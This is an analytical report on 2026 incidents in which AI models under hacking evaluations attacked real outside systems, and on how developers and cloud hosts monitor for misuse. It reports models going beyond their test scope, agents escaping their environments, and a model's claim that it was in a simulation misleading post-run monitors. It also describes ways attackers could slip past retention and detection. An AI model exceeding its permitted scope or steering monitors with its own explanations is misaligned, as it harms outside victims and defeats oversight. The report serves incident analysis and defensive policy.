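| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 0.0004% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |
| 90% | 126,905 | Over 99.9% | 81% |

Catching one affected run would probably have prompted a full review, so the third column better shows whether a sample would have led to one. The last column matters more to the victims, since each needs to hear about its own incident. A 95% chance of finding all three would require reviewing about 97.5% of the runs.

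If reviewers recognise only half of the affected runs they read, their chance of finding at least one in a 10% sample falls from 47% to 26%.

Sampling works much better when the behaviour is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had acted beyond the limits of one of the institute's hacking exercises, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. Someone who read four of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 62% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. In Anthropic's own review, only about one run in 23,500 was affected.

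People could not have read all 141,006 transcripts. At ten minutes each, the reading would occupy about 12 people for a year, and ten minutes is optimistic because the affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Software has to do most of the reading, so developers have to decide what it should look for.

Reviewers can look for the faulty condition instead of the harm. Suppose the logs of 500 of the 141,006 runs showed an internet connection that the runs should not have had. A 1% sample would include at least one of those runs with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The figure of 500 is invented, but a faulty setup will usually affect more runs than the few in which a model does damage, so reviewers who check whether a run could get online have many more chances to find the problem than those who check whether it attacked anyone.

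The first stage of Anthropic's wider scan looked for traces of internet access. It selected 2% of transcripts, which included all seven affected runs that Anthropic knows of. A random 2% would have had only about a 13% chance of including any of them. Because filters like this find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to look for, a small random sample is still worth reading as well.

### How long discovery took

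In the Hugging Face case, unlike Anthropic's, the victim found the attack first. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Who discovered it | Victims notified | Public disclosure |
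|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while assembling transcripts for METR | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three Claude models, three incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 27 July, but one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |

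The January case went unnoticed for at least six months, and the April case for about three. OpenAI identified its agents within nine days of the start of the attack, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. This attack was also much larger, involving about 700 agents according to METR's investigation, published in August. An attack on that scale against a technology company is easier to notice than a single agent logging in to a small firm's server.

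In the July cases, Anthropic took three days to notify the victims after discovery. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, so faster notification would have made little difference to them. Legal reporting deadlines also do little to shorten the delay before discovery if, as The Next Web points out, they start only when the company knows.

An incident can be discovered late only if the records still exist. Anthropic could investigate the January run in August because it had kept the transcript. Under the 30-day retention period common for customers' conversations, the transcript would have been deleted by early March at the latest, unless something had flagged it. The privacy argument for short retention is much weaker for evaluations, since most of the text comes from a model working on an invented task. After an incident, though, the transcript may contain the victim's data, which the developer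 has no right to circulate. Developers could keep evaluation transcripts for a year or more and restrict access to any that turn out to include outsiders' data.

There may be cases beyond the known ones. The Next Web also reports that researchers claim OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### One vendor shared by several developers

SC Media reports that Irregular built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web concludes that the incidents are a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. For Anthropic, this seems at least half right. All four cases involved the same vendor and the same mismatch between the prompt and the machines, so they are better counted as one operational fault that went unnoticed four times. The models' behaviour is a separate matter, because the unreleased research model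 stopped when it identified its target as real, while Opus 4.7 carried on.

The pattern may extend beyond Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web describes the Meta case only briefly, saying that a model hacked a real company during a safety test. Irregular's link to the OpenAI incident needs more evidence. Even if Irregular was involved there, the fault was different. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models broke out of their environment through an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open.

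Three incidents involving Irregular are only weak evidence that its work is worse than other vendors', because its share of the industry's outsourced hacking tests does not appear to be public. If incidents struck those tests at random, the chance that three unrelated incidents would all involve one given vendor would be about 22% (0.6³) if it ran 60% of the tests, but only 0.8% if it ran 20%. Changing vendor would not remove the risk either. In the AISI case, AISI ran its own test and had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its normal practice at the time.

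Irregular has commented only briefly in public. A spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*) that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation and appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

If several developers rely on the same vendor's environments, one mistake can affect all of them, whoever is at fault. Banks' models can fail together in a similar way when they share data or methods. The vendor is the only party that works with every client's tests, so it is in the best position to warn the others. In July, Anthropic learned from a competitor's public statement that it should check its evaluations.

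A developer could require its vendors to tell every client when they find a fault in an environment that clients share. The warning would need to give only the fault and the dates, not the client or the model. Vendors might worry about admitting mistakes to all their customers at once, so developers would have to avoid dropping a vendor just for reporting one. Otherwise, each developer would have to find the fault itself, possibly after its own agents have reached someone else's systems.

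### Monitoring after August 2026

On 31 August Anthropic admitted that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For that work, the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. It focused mainly on model weights, customer data and Anthropic's own systems, but the incidents took place in another company's environment. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to them.

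By the end of August, Anthropic had added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic deployed a similar classifier in higher-risk training environments, which it had paused for several weeks. It also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found several more faulty setups that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

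Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. These results probably overstate how well the new monitors will do on future incidents, because known incidents are easier to catch.

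More worryingly, a separate set of new monitors, which read the model's reasoning after a run ends, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. The company withdrew this explanation in September as too strong because it had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

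Developers should therefore record what an agent did, including which outside systems it contacted, separately from its explanation of why. If a monitor sees only the actions, the agent's explanation cannot lead it to drop an alert. Such a monitor will raise more false alarms, because some actions are harmless in context. A developer might therefore use the model's reasoning to decide which alerts to check first, but not to dismiss any.

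### Conditions for outside evaluators

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to written practices. Each of the main practices corresponds to something that went wrong in 2026.

| Practice | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | The prompt said there was no access, but there was |
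| Confirm that the task can be solved | In two of the July incidents, Claude could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere |
| State which systems are in and out of scope, as an instruction | None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did this |
| Monitor each run continuously, and stop it and alert a person if it goes out of scope | Nobody noticed for months |

Continuous monitoring might have prevented the January case. Checking that the task could be solved would not have, because the model broke the exercise after it had started. The practices overlap throughout, so one may catch what another misses. This is sensible because Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection.

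Anthropic has resumed outside hacking evaluations under these conditions and says it follows them itself. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. For evaluations that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

The published practices have two gaps that matter for tracking. They require the monitor to alert a person but set no deadline for the evaluator to tell Anthropic, so an evaluator could stop a run, fix the setup and never report it. At the end of August, the practices also did not yet cover partners who, like evaluators, use Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards, but do so for their own work. Anthropic said it was developing similar practices for these partners.

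Evaluators have legitimate reasons to resist closer monitoring by the developer. They are supposed to judge the model independently, and a developer that watches every test could learn the questions and train the next model to pass them. Evaluators may also hold information from governments or rival developers. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to run the monitor and keep the transcripts, but alert the developer within hours whenever an agent leaves its permitted scope. The alert could include the time, the model version and the outside system affected, but omit the test itself.

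### Coverage of internal use

Besides running evaluations, a developer's staff use agents to write code, run experiments and manage computers, often with access to systems that customers cannot reach. In an earlier risk assessment, Anthropic said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". By 31 August it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

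"Most" could mean 55% or 99%, but what the unmonitored part contains matters more than its size. Thousands of short coding tasks without network access may pose little risk, while a few projects too confidential for the monitoring team to see could include the most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A developer could publish the share of agent runs it monitors at each level of access and the typical time between an action and its review without revealing anything about the projects.

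Monitoring staff has drawbacks that monitoring evaluations does not. Employees may use the same agent to draft a complaint about their manager, ask about a medical problem or prepare a report to a regulator. If they believe security staff read everything, some will move to a personal account on another company's model, where their employer has no records. An employer could instead monitor the agent's actions on all runs and open the conversation only after a flag and a second person's approval. This would cover most of the danger from agents while leaving most employees' conversations unread.

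Outside checks on internal use began in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a March test of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it free access to their models.

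The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers can see. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can find weak arguments in a report, but they are unlikely to find an incident that the developer has missed.

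METR's agreement to investigate the four evaluation incidents is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, and its November report on Anthropic's research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic found the January case while assembling the transcripts METR would need for the investigation.

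## Cloud platforms that host the model

Anthropic found its four evaluation incidents because it had the transcripts. When a cloud company hosts the model, the developer may not have transcripts to search, and for many models the host doesn't have them either.

### How hosting separates the developer from the evidence

A developer has to give a cloud host a working copy of its model before the host can rent it out. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the model and the software that runs it into a "model deployment account". The Bedrock team owns and operates one of these accounts for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area). Developers cannot enter the accounts, so they cannot read Bedrock's logs or customers' conversations, according to an answer in *Amazon Bedrock*, a thread on AWS's support forum. Anthropic therefore depends on AWS to find out who breaks its usage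 policy for Claude on Bedrock.

Until June 2026, AWS had few records of model use to review. AWS told customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs or share them with model developers, and that no human had access to them. Its monitoring was fully automatic. According to the version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in place just before the release of Claude Fable 5, classifiers labelled each exchange with a type of harm and a level of confidence, and AWS used the totals to look for recurring behaviour.

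AWS could therefore learn that an account had triggered a hacking classifier forty times in a week, but it could not read the requests afterward. The only remaining copies would be in the customer's own logs, if the customer kept any.

### From no retention to review by AWS

This changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and required 30 days of data retention. Bedrock customers had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share` before they could use the model, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that they had no alternative setting. AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic also required human review, and that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS changed its service terms the same day. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded new language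 in which customers consented to the transfer of their content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection.

Anthropic and AWS gave conflicting accounts of where the data went. Anthropic said on its support page that data retained from Bedrock stayed in AWS. AWS's own accounts were inconsistent, because it told customers in a separate launch notice (AWS, 2026) that Bedrock kept their data within AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, suggested that both companies' accounts could be true if the text was stored in AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. He added that neither company had put a clear answer in writing.

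AWS withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June at Anthropic's request, for reasons unrelated to retention, and later restored it. That summer the answer in the support thread still listed `provider_data_share` as the only setting Fable 5 accepted.

The next change came with Fable 5.1. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that, in the service terms dated 1 September, AWS deleted the sentence in which customers instructed it to transfer their content to Anthropic. Six days later, AWS (2026) described a "new" setting, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps conversations and its own staff may review them. It called `provider_data_share` legacy and said that Bedrock did not share data with the developer.

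ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) summarises the September edit as the removal of language requiring explicit consent to the transfer. AWS seems to have removed that language because it had stopped offering the transfer, though the summary could suggest that AWS may now send conversations to Anthropic without asking.

Neither company appears to have explained the change publicly, but the most likely reason is customer pressure. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic announced that it was developing other ways to handle retained data because many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. PYMNTS made the same connection in its headline, *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. But this explanation is inferred from the timing, since Anthropic was announcing a different arrangement, Enterprise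 Frontier Safeguards, and did not mention `aws_review`.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever received any conversations from Bedrock. AWS says it does not share content with developers "today", which does not rule out sharing from June to August. The June documents show that customers had to permit sharing, but not that AWS sent anything.

### How the retention modes work

Bedrock now has four retention modes, which AWS ranks from strictest to most permissive:

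1. `none`: Zero data retention.
2. `default`: The model's own policy applies. AWS may keep data for safety purposes, but the developer does not receive it.
3. `aws_review`: AWS may keep the data and have its staff review it.
4. `provider_data_share`: The customer also permits sharing with the developer, although AWS no longer makes use of this permission.

Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock accepts a request only if the customer's mode is at or above it. Customers can choose a mode for a single project or for their whole account in one region. There is also a fifth value, `inherit`. Bedrock checks the project first, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value that isn't `inherit`.

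Suppose a hospital group's security team has set the group's account to `none`, and a programmer there has a project set to `inherit`. When she asks Claude Fable 5.2 to summarise patient notes, Bedrock applies the account's setting, `none`, to the project. Fable 5.2 requires at least `aws_review`, two steps higher, so Bedrock returns an error and the model never processes the notes. If she sends the same request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that permits `none`, she gets her summary and AWS keeps no copy.

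The programmer could ask for permission to set her project to `aws_review`. Bedrock would then use the project's value and accept the request. AWS would keep her Fable conversations for up to 30 days. It would still keep nothing from Opus 4.8, because a customer's mode only sets what AWS is allowed to do, and what AWS does within those limits depends on the model's requirement.

The hospital could also adopt a policy that stops anyone in the organisation from choosing a mode other than `none`. AWS re:Post's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns that such a policy prevents changes but does not set the mode. New accounts start at `inherit`, so an administrator must also set each one to `none`.

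These rules protect customers' choices, but they make the record of an attack depend on which model the attacker used. If a campaign moves from Fable to Opus 4.8 under one Bedrock account, AWS stops storing its conversations. In June, AWS described how this could happen within a single task. If a safety classifier declined a Fable 5 request and the customer had Opus 4.8 answer it instead, AWS applied the rules for Opus 4.8 and did not keep the answer. An investigator could then find the suspicious request but not see what the attacker had learned from it.

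### Rules that follow the model

Anthropic imposes these requirements on its Covered Models, which are substantially more capable than earlier models in areas such as hacking or scientific reasoning. Anthropic says its policies for these models "follow the model" to every platform that offers it, including other companies' clouds.

In practice, the data retention requirement mostly applies wherever the model is hosted. AWS and Google refuse to run Fable for ordinary customers who have not agreed to it. But Anthropic requires data to be kept for at least 30 days, while AWS and Google promise to keep it for up to 30 days. A host can meet both terms only by deleting the data on the thirtieth day. If it deleted everything after ten days, it would keep its promise to customers but break Anthropic's rule.

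AWS gives customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards zero data retention until 31 December 2026. During that period, only the real-time checks apply to their use of the model.

It is also unclear which requirements apply to Claude Mythos. In June, AWS listed both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as requiring data sharing. Its November list of models that require `aws_review` includes three versions of Fable but none of Mythos, even though AWS (2026) offers Mythos 5.1 to a limited group. Perhaps those customers have separate contracts with the same requirements. A public statement would be most useful for Mythos because its hacking and biology abilities are intact.

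A larger problem is that the policy only partly achieves its purpose, which is to reveal misuse spread over many requests and accounts. The retention requirement applies at each company that hosts the model, but it may not be possible to compare the companies' records. Suppose an attacker sends 30 requests each through Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud. If Anthropic cannot read the two hosts' records, each company has a complete record of 30 requests, but none has all 90.

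### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google has a special category, "Advanced AI", for powerful models from other companies. It includes every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It includes newer versions of the less restricted Claude Opus and Sonnet only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals.

Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for these models, stores them for up to 30 days in the customer's chosen region, and uses them only to monitor for abuse. Google and the developer both analyse the logs with automated tools. Google's staff may then read flagged prompts, ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept these terms once for each project.

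Google monitors most of its own models less closely. For ordinary Gemini models, it logs prompts only if a classifier finds suspicious activity, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. A bank with such an agreement could move a task from Gemini to Claude Fable on the same platform and go from no abuse logging to complete logging. Google may log Fable more closely because Fable is more dangerous than those Gemini models, or because Anthropic insists on it.

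Google's requirement that customers share retained data with Anthropic still conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's statement may be out of date. It names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AWS had a similar requirement when those versions came out, then dropped it. Alternatively, Anthropic's tools may analyse the data inside Google's cloud, and Google may count this as sharing even though the data stays there. That would fit Google's remark that developers' tools examine the logs. Anthropic's statement cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic said the same about Bedrock in June while AWS was saying that data would leave its boundary. A customer who needs to know should get the answer in a contract.

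Anthropic itself runs Fable in Microsoft Foundry, so it receives conversations as a normal part of providing the service. Data retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, the unit in which customers buy Microsoft's cloud services. A customer whose subscription has zero data retention must create another subscription to use Fable, unless the customer qualifies for the temporary exemption.

Anthropic also receives conversations through Claude Platform on AWS. According to ConductAtlas, AWS added terms in May 2026 under which Anthropic processes these conversations outside AWS, in locations that Anthropic chooses.

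The hosts also treat OpenAI's models differently. AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, and it lists no retention for a few openly available models. Google keeps all traffic for the four model families in its Advanced AI category. If an attacker split a task into harmless-looking pieces that never set off a classifier, Google would have a record of every piece and AWS would have none.

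| Host and model | What is kept | For how long | Who reviews it | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff for flagged traffic | No conversations; AWS may share usage information |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | No conversations; AWS may share usage information |
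| Claude Platform on AWS, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems; its approved reviewers in some cases | Conversations, since Anthropic runs the service |
| Google Cloud (Google-managed), Claude Fable | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's and Anthropic's automated tools; Google staff for flagged prompts | Unresolved |
| Google Cloud, OpenAI's Advanced AI models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's and OpenAI's automated tools; Google staff for flagged prompts | Results of OpenAI's own tools, at least; access to the text is unclear |
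| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems; its approved reviewers in some cases | Conversations, since Anthropic runs the model |

These are the standard terms. They do not apply to customers with an approved exemption.

### The customers' objection

Many companies chose Bedrock because AWS acted as an intermediary between them and the model developers. Farris called this neutrality the service's entire value and argued that the June terms turned Bedrock into Anthropic's own service with fewer features. InfoQ notes that Bedrock had passed customers' legal and security reviews because of the earlier guarantee, so those customers had to reconsider their approval.

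Much of the objection concerns legal work customers would have to do. If Anthropic can read a customer's data, it becomes a sub-processor, a further company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer may have to amend contracts, update the list of sub-processors it gives its own clients, and check its legal basis for each use. US healthcare providers need a specific contract with any company that handles patient data for them. One person quoted by InfoQ had such a contract with AWS but did not know whether Anthropic would offer one for Bedrock. A German user called the change a deal breaker.

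Farris also worried that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand the retained data from Anthropic. The law lets them obtain data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Because Amazon is also a US company, retention matters more here than the addition of Anthropic. Before June, AWS had no stored Bedrock conversations to hand over, but under `aws_review` it has up to 30 days of them.

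Farris's complaint about the launch is harder to dispute. AWS introduced data sharing alongside the model without warning security teams. It published instructions for turning sharing on before the policy for blocking it. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account.

Anthropic's main reply is that it needs stored data to catch misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. It adds that some attackers steal business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The company denies that it wanted the data for training and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

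This reply gives a good reason for somebody to keep the data, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to be the one keeping it. By September, Anthropic was evidently willing to let AWS keep it. The strongest argument for giving the developer access is that only the developer can compare Bedrock's traffic with its own, and that comparison is lost under `aws_review`.

The new arrangement does not fully answer the customers' objection either. Their conversations stay within the boundary they chose, but Amazon's staff may now read some of them, which nobody could do before. A law firm with privileged documents may care little which outside company the reader works for.

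### Hosts as reviewers

AWS has some advantages over Anthropic as a reviewer. It knows its customers' history and which other services they rent, which may include the servers an attacker uses. It also hosts models from several developers. If an attacker gave up on Fable and tried less protected models, as Zhipu's staff did, and did all of this on Bedrock, AWS could see the whole sequence under one account, while each developer would see at most its own part. However, AWS would have the full text only for Fable, since it keeps nothing from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models.

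A host is probably worse than Anthropic at recognising new kinds of misuse, because Anthropic's investigators study attacks on Claude full time and know which methods have worked recently. AWS's reviewers need that knowledge too, but the published terms don't require Anthropic to share it or AWS to act on it by a deadline. A host may also hesitate to suspend a large customer that spends far more on the host's other services than on the model.

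If AWS detects a possible violation, it emails the address on the account to ask about the customer's use of Bedrock. It may suspend access if the customer doesn't reply or fails to comply with the terms. This works well when a thief is using an honest customer's key, because the email warns the victim. But an attacker who holds the account also gets the warning, and can invent an explanation or move to another account.

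### Stolen cloud credentials

Hosts are best placed to detect the use of stolen credentials, because they issue the credentials and know how each customer normally behaves. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service. In 2025 it took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that members had collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into the service, and sold that access to others. Some buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

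OpenAI had developed the models, but the stolen credentials belonged to Microsoft's customers, so Microsoft had the records that could link those credentials. A host can compare the networks, times of day and amount of traffic associated with a key to the key's history. It can also notice when similar requests made with several unrelated customers' keys start coming through the same server. Each of those customers might notice only an unusually large bill. These checks don't require anyone to read a conversation, so they would work even under zero data retention.

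To learn what the buyers were making, though, Microsoft would have needed classifier results or the content itself. A host also can't tell from a successful case how many similar groups it misses. Thieves who use a busy company's key sparingly, during that company's working hours, would be much harder to find.

An unexpected change in a Bedrock account's retention mode from `none` to `aws_review` could be another sign of a stolen key and is a reason to check who made the change. A thief with a key to an account set to `none` can use older models without leaving stored conversations, but has to loosen the setting to use Fable. Farris warned in June that customers' security tools might miss such a change because one of Bedrock's two access points recorded it under a different name from the one those tools monitored. Customers can fix this by adding the second name to their alerts.

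### What hosts tell developers

AWS's service terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, allow it to share more with model developers than it has publicly said it shares. AWS may give a model's developer information about a customer's use of the model, as long as that information excludes the customer's content. This wording seems broad enough to cover account numbers and counts of flagged requests.

Before Fable 5, AWS also said that it "may compile and share classifier metrics" with developers. In its November description of abuse detection, AWS says only that it does not share the retained prompts and outputs. AWS has not said in either case how often it shares these metrics, or whether they are totals for a whole model or counts for each account.

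A provision added in June 2026 is more specific but less useful for safety. Some Anthropic products, such as Claude Code, put metadata in the requests they send to Bedrock. The provision lets AWS tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present, for the stated purpose of measuring how much people use each product. An investigator might learn from this that an attack ran through Claude Code, but the provision does not mention customers' identities.

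Anthropic could miss an attack if the statistics gave only a total across customers rather than a count for each account. Suppose 2,000 customers each draw an average of 10 flags a month, and an attack adds 100 flags to one account. The total rises from 20,000 to 20,100. If flags follow the Poisson distribution used earlier, random variation typically moves the total by about 141, the square root of 20,000, so Anthropic would have no reason to notice the increase. The count for the attacker's account rises from 10 to 110, far more than its typical random variation of about 3.

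Counts for each account would therefore reveal an attack that a total would hide, even without names. AWS could replace each account number with a code that stays the same from month to month, and Anthropic could ask AWS to investigate the account behind a given code. But Anthropic could not match that code to an account on its own API unless the two companies also agreed on a way to compare customers' identities.

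## Detecting misuse in conversations the developer may not read

A developer can detect from per-account counts that something is wrong on a host's platform, but usually has to analyse the conversations to find out what. Many customers cannot allow that. Law firms hold privileged documents and banks hold inside information, and both must follow rules about who may see them.

Better software does not remove the conflict, because a monitor cannot detect that today's request completes something an attacker began three weeks ago unless it has the earlier request or something computed from it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. A monitor could store only scores or short summaries, which expose less. But a summary may still include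 a patient's diagnosis, and an investigator who learns of a new attack method cannot search a list of scores for it.

### Storage, keys, software and people

Arguments about retention often combine four separate questions: where the content is stored, who holds the encryption keys, whether software may analyse it, and whether a person may read it. Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the key can recover it. If a hospital kept the key, a developer could store the hospital's conversations for a month without being able to read them. The hospital might also let a program scan the text while barring all of the developer's employees from opening it.

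Under the retention rule Anthropic introduced in June 2026, it stores conversations from its own API, analyses them with software, and lets approved reviewers open some of them. Eligible customers can add their own keys. Two newer designs change more of this arrangement, but software still analyses everything in both.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing. Automated systems check each request individually when it arrives, as they already do under zero data retention (ZDR). The content then stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

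Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the two conversations might reveal preparations for an attack.

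If the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal giving the activity's type and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. If the customer appeals, it can send OpenAI the relevant content. The existing ZDR exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

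OpenAI did not explain how the software decides which interactions are related. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* also noted that the company gave little detail on false positives. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether it did either. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

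### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The coverage of the beta describes roughly this sequence:

1. The customer sends a request. Real-time classifiers check it and Claude answers.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to the customer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
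3. The customer keeps the records for 30 days. Anthropic's software unlocks them for occasional 15-minute scans and looks for patterns of serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials.
4. If the software finds such a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text.
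5. The customer's security team collects the case, reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

The customer may need its own logs for the last step, investigating an alert. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the customer owns the storage and controls the keys, but the records are in a protected format that its staff cannot read directly. Staff presumably match the transcript identifiers to the company's ordinary logs.

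On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the host runs the safeguards and keeps the whole data flow in its own environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the beta also excludes uploaded files, batch results, code-execution containers and the session data of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents. Anthropic may still store that data, so customers that turn on EFS cannot assume that all their content has moved to their own cloud. EFS also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US law on health records, although healthcare was one of the industries Anthropic consulted.

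Anthropic says the software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic does not say how long the window is. Its length determines what an attacker could hide by working slowly. In the earlier example where honest users kept to one channel, an attacker drew an average of 12 flags in a month, and a pooled monitor with a threshold of 5 caught 99% of such attackers. If the attacker spreads the same work over four months, the average falls to 3 flags a month. A monitor that looks at each month separately has an 18.5% chance of catching the attacker in any one month, and 1 − 0.815⁴, or about 56%, over all four. Overlapping windows would do somewhat better.

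### Zero retention in the meantime

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that retention was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Three weeks later, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they waited for EFS. The beta came 83 days after the announcement. On AWS the exemption can last until 31 December, about four months in total.

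During this time, nobody could search these customers' past conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic may have considered the risk small because it had to confirm each organisation's eligibility, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warned that applying did not guarantee access. Those checks reduce the chance that a customer is an attacker, but they do much less to stop someone using a customer's stolen credentials, a threat Anthropic had given as a reason for monitoring business traffic.

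### What each party receives

In September, the two designs seemed to differ sharply over who would receive alerts. OpenAI would receive a signal, while Anthropic said its flags would go directly to the customer, whose people would "take it from there". The beta narrowed this difference. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, said Anthropic would also get an alert but could not access the related data.

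| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud storage |
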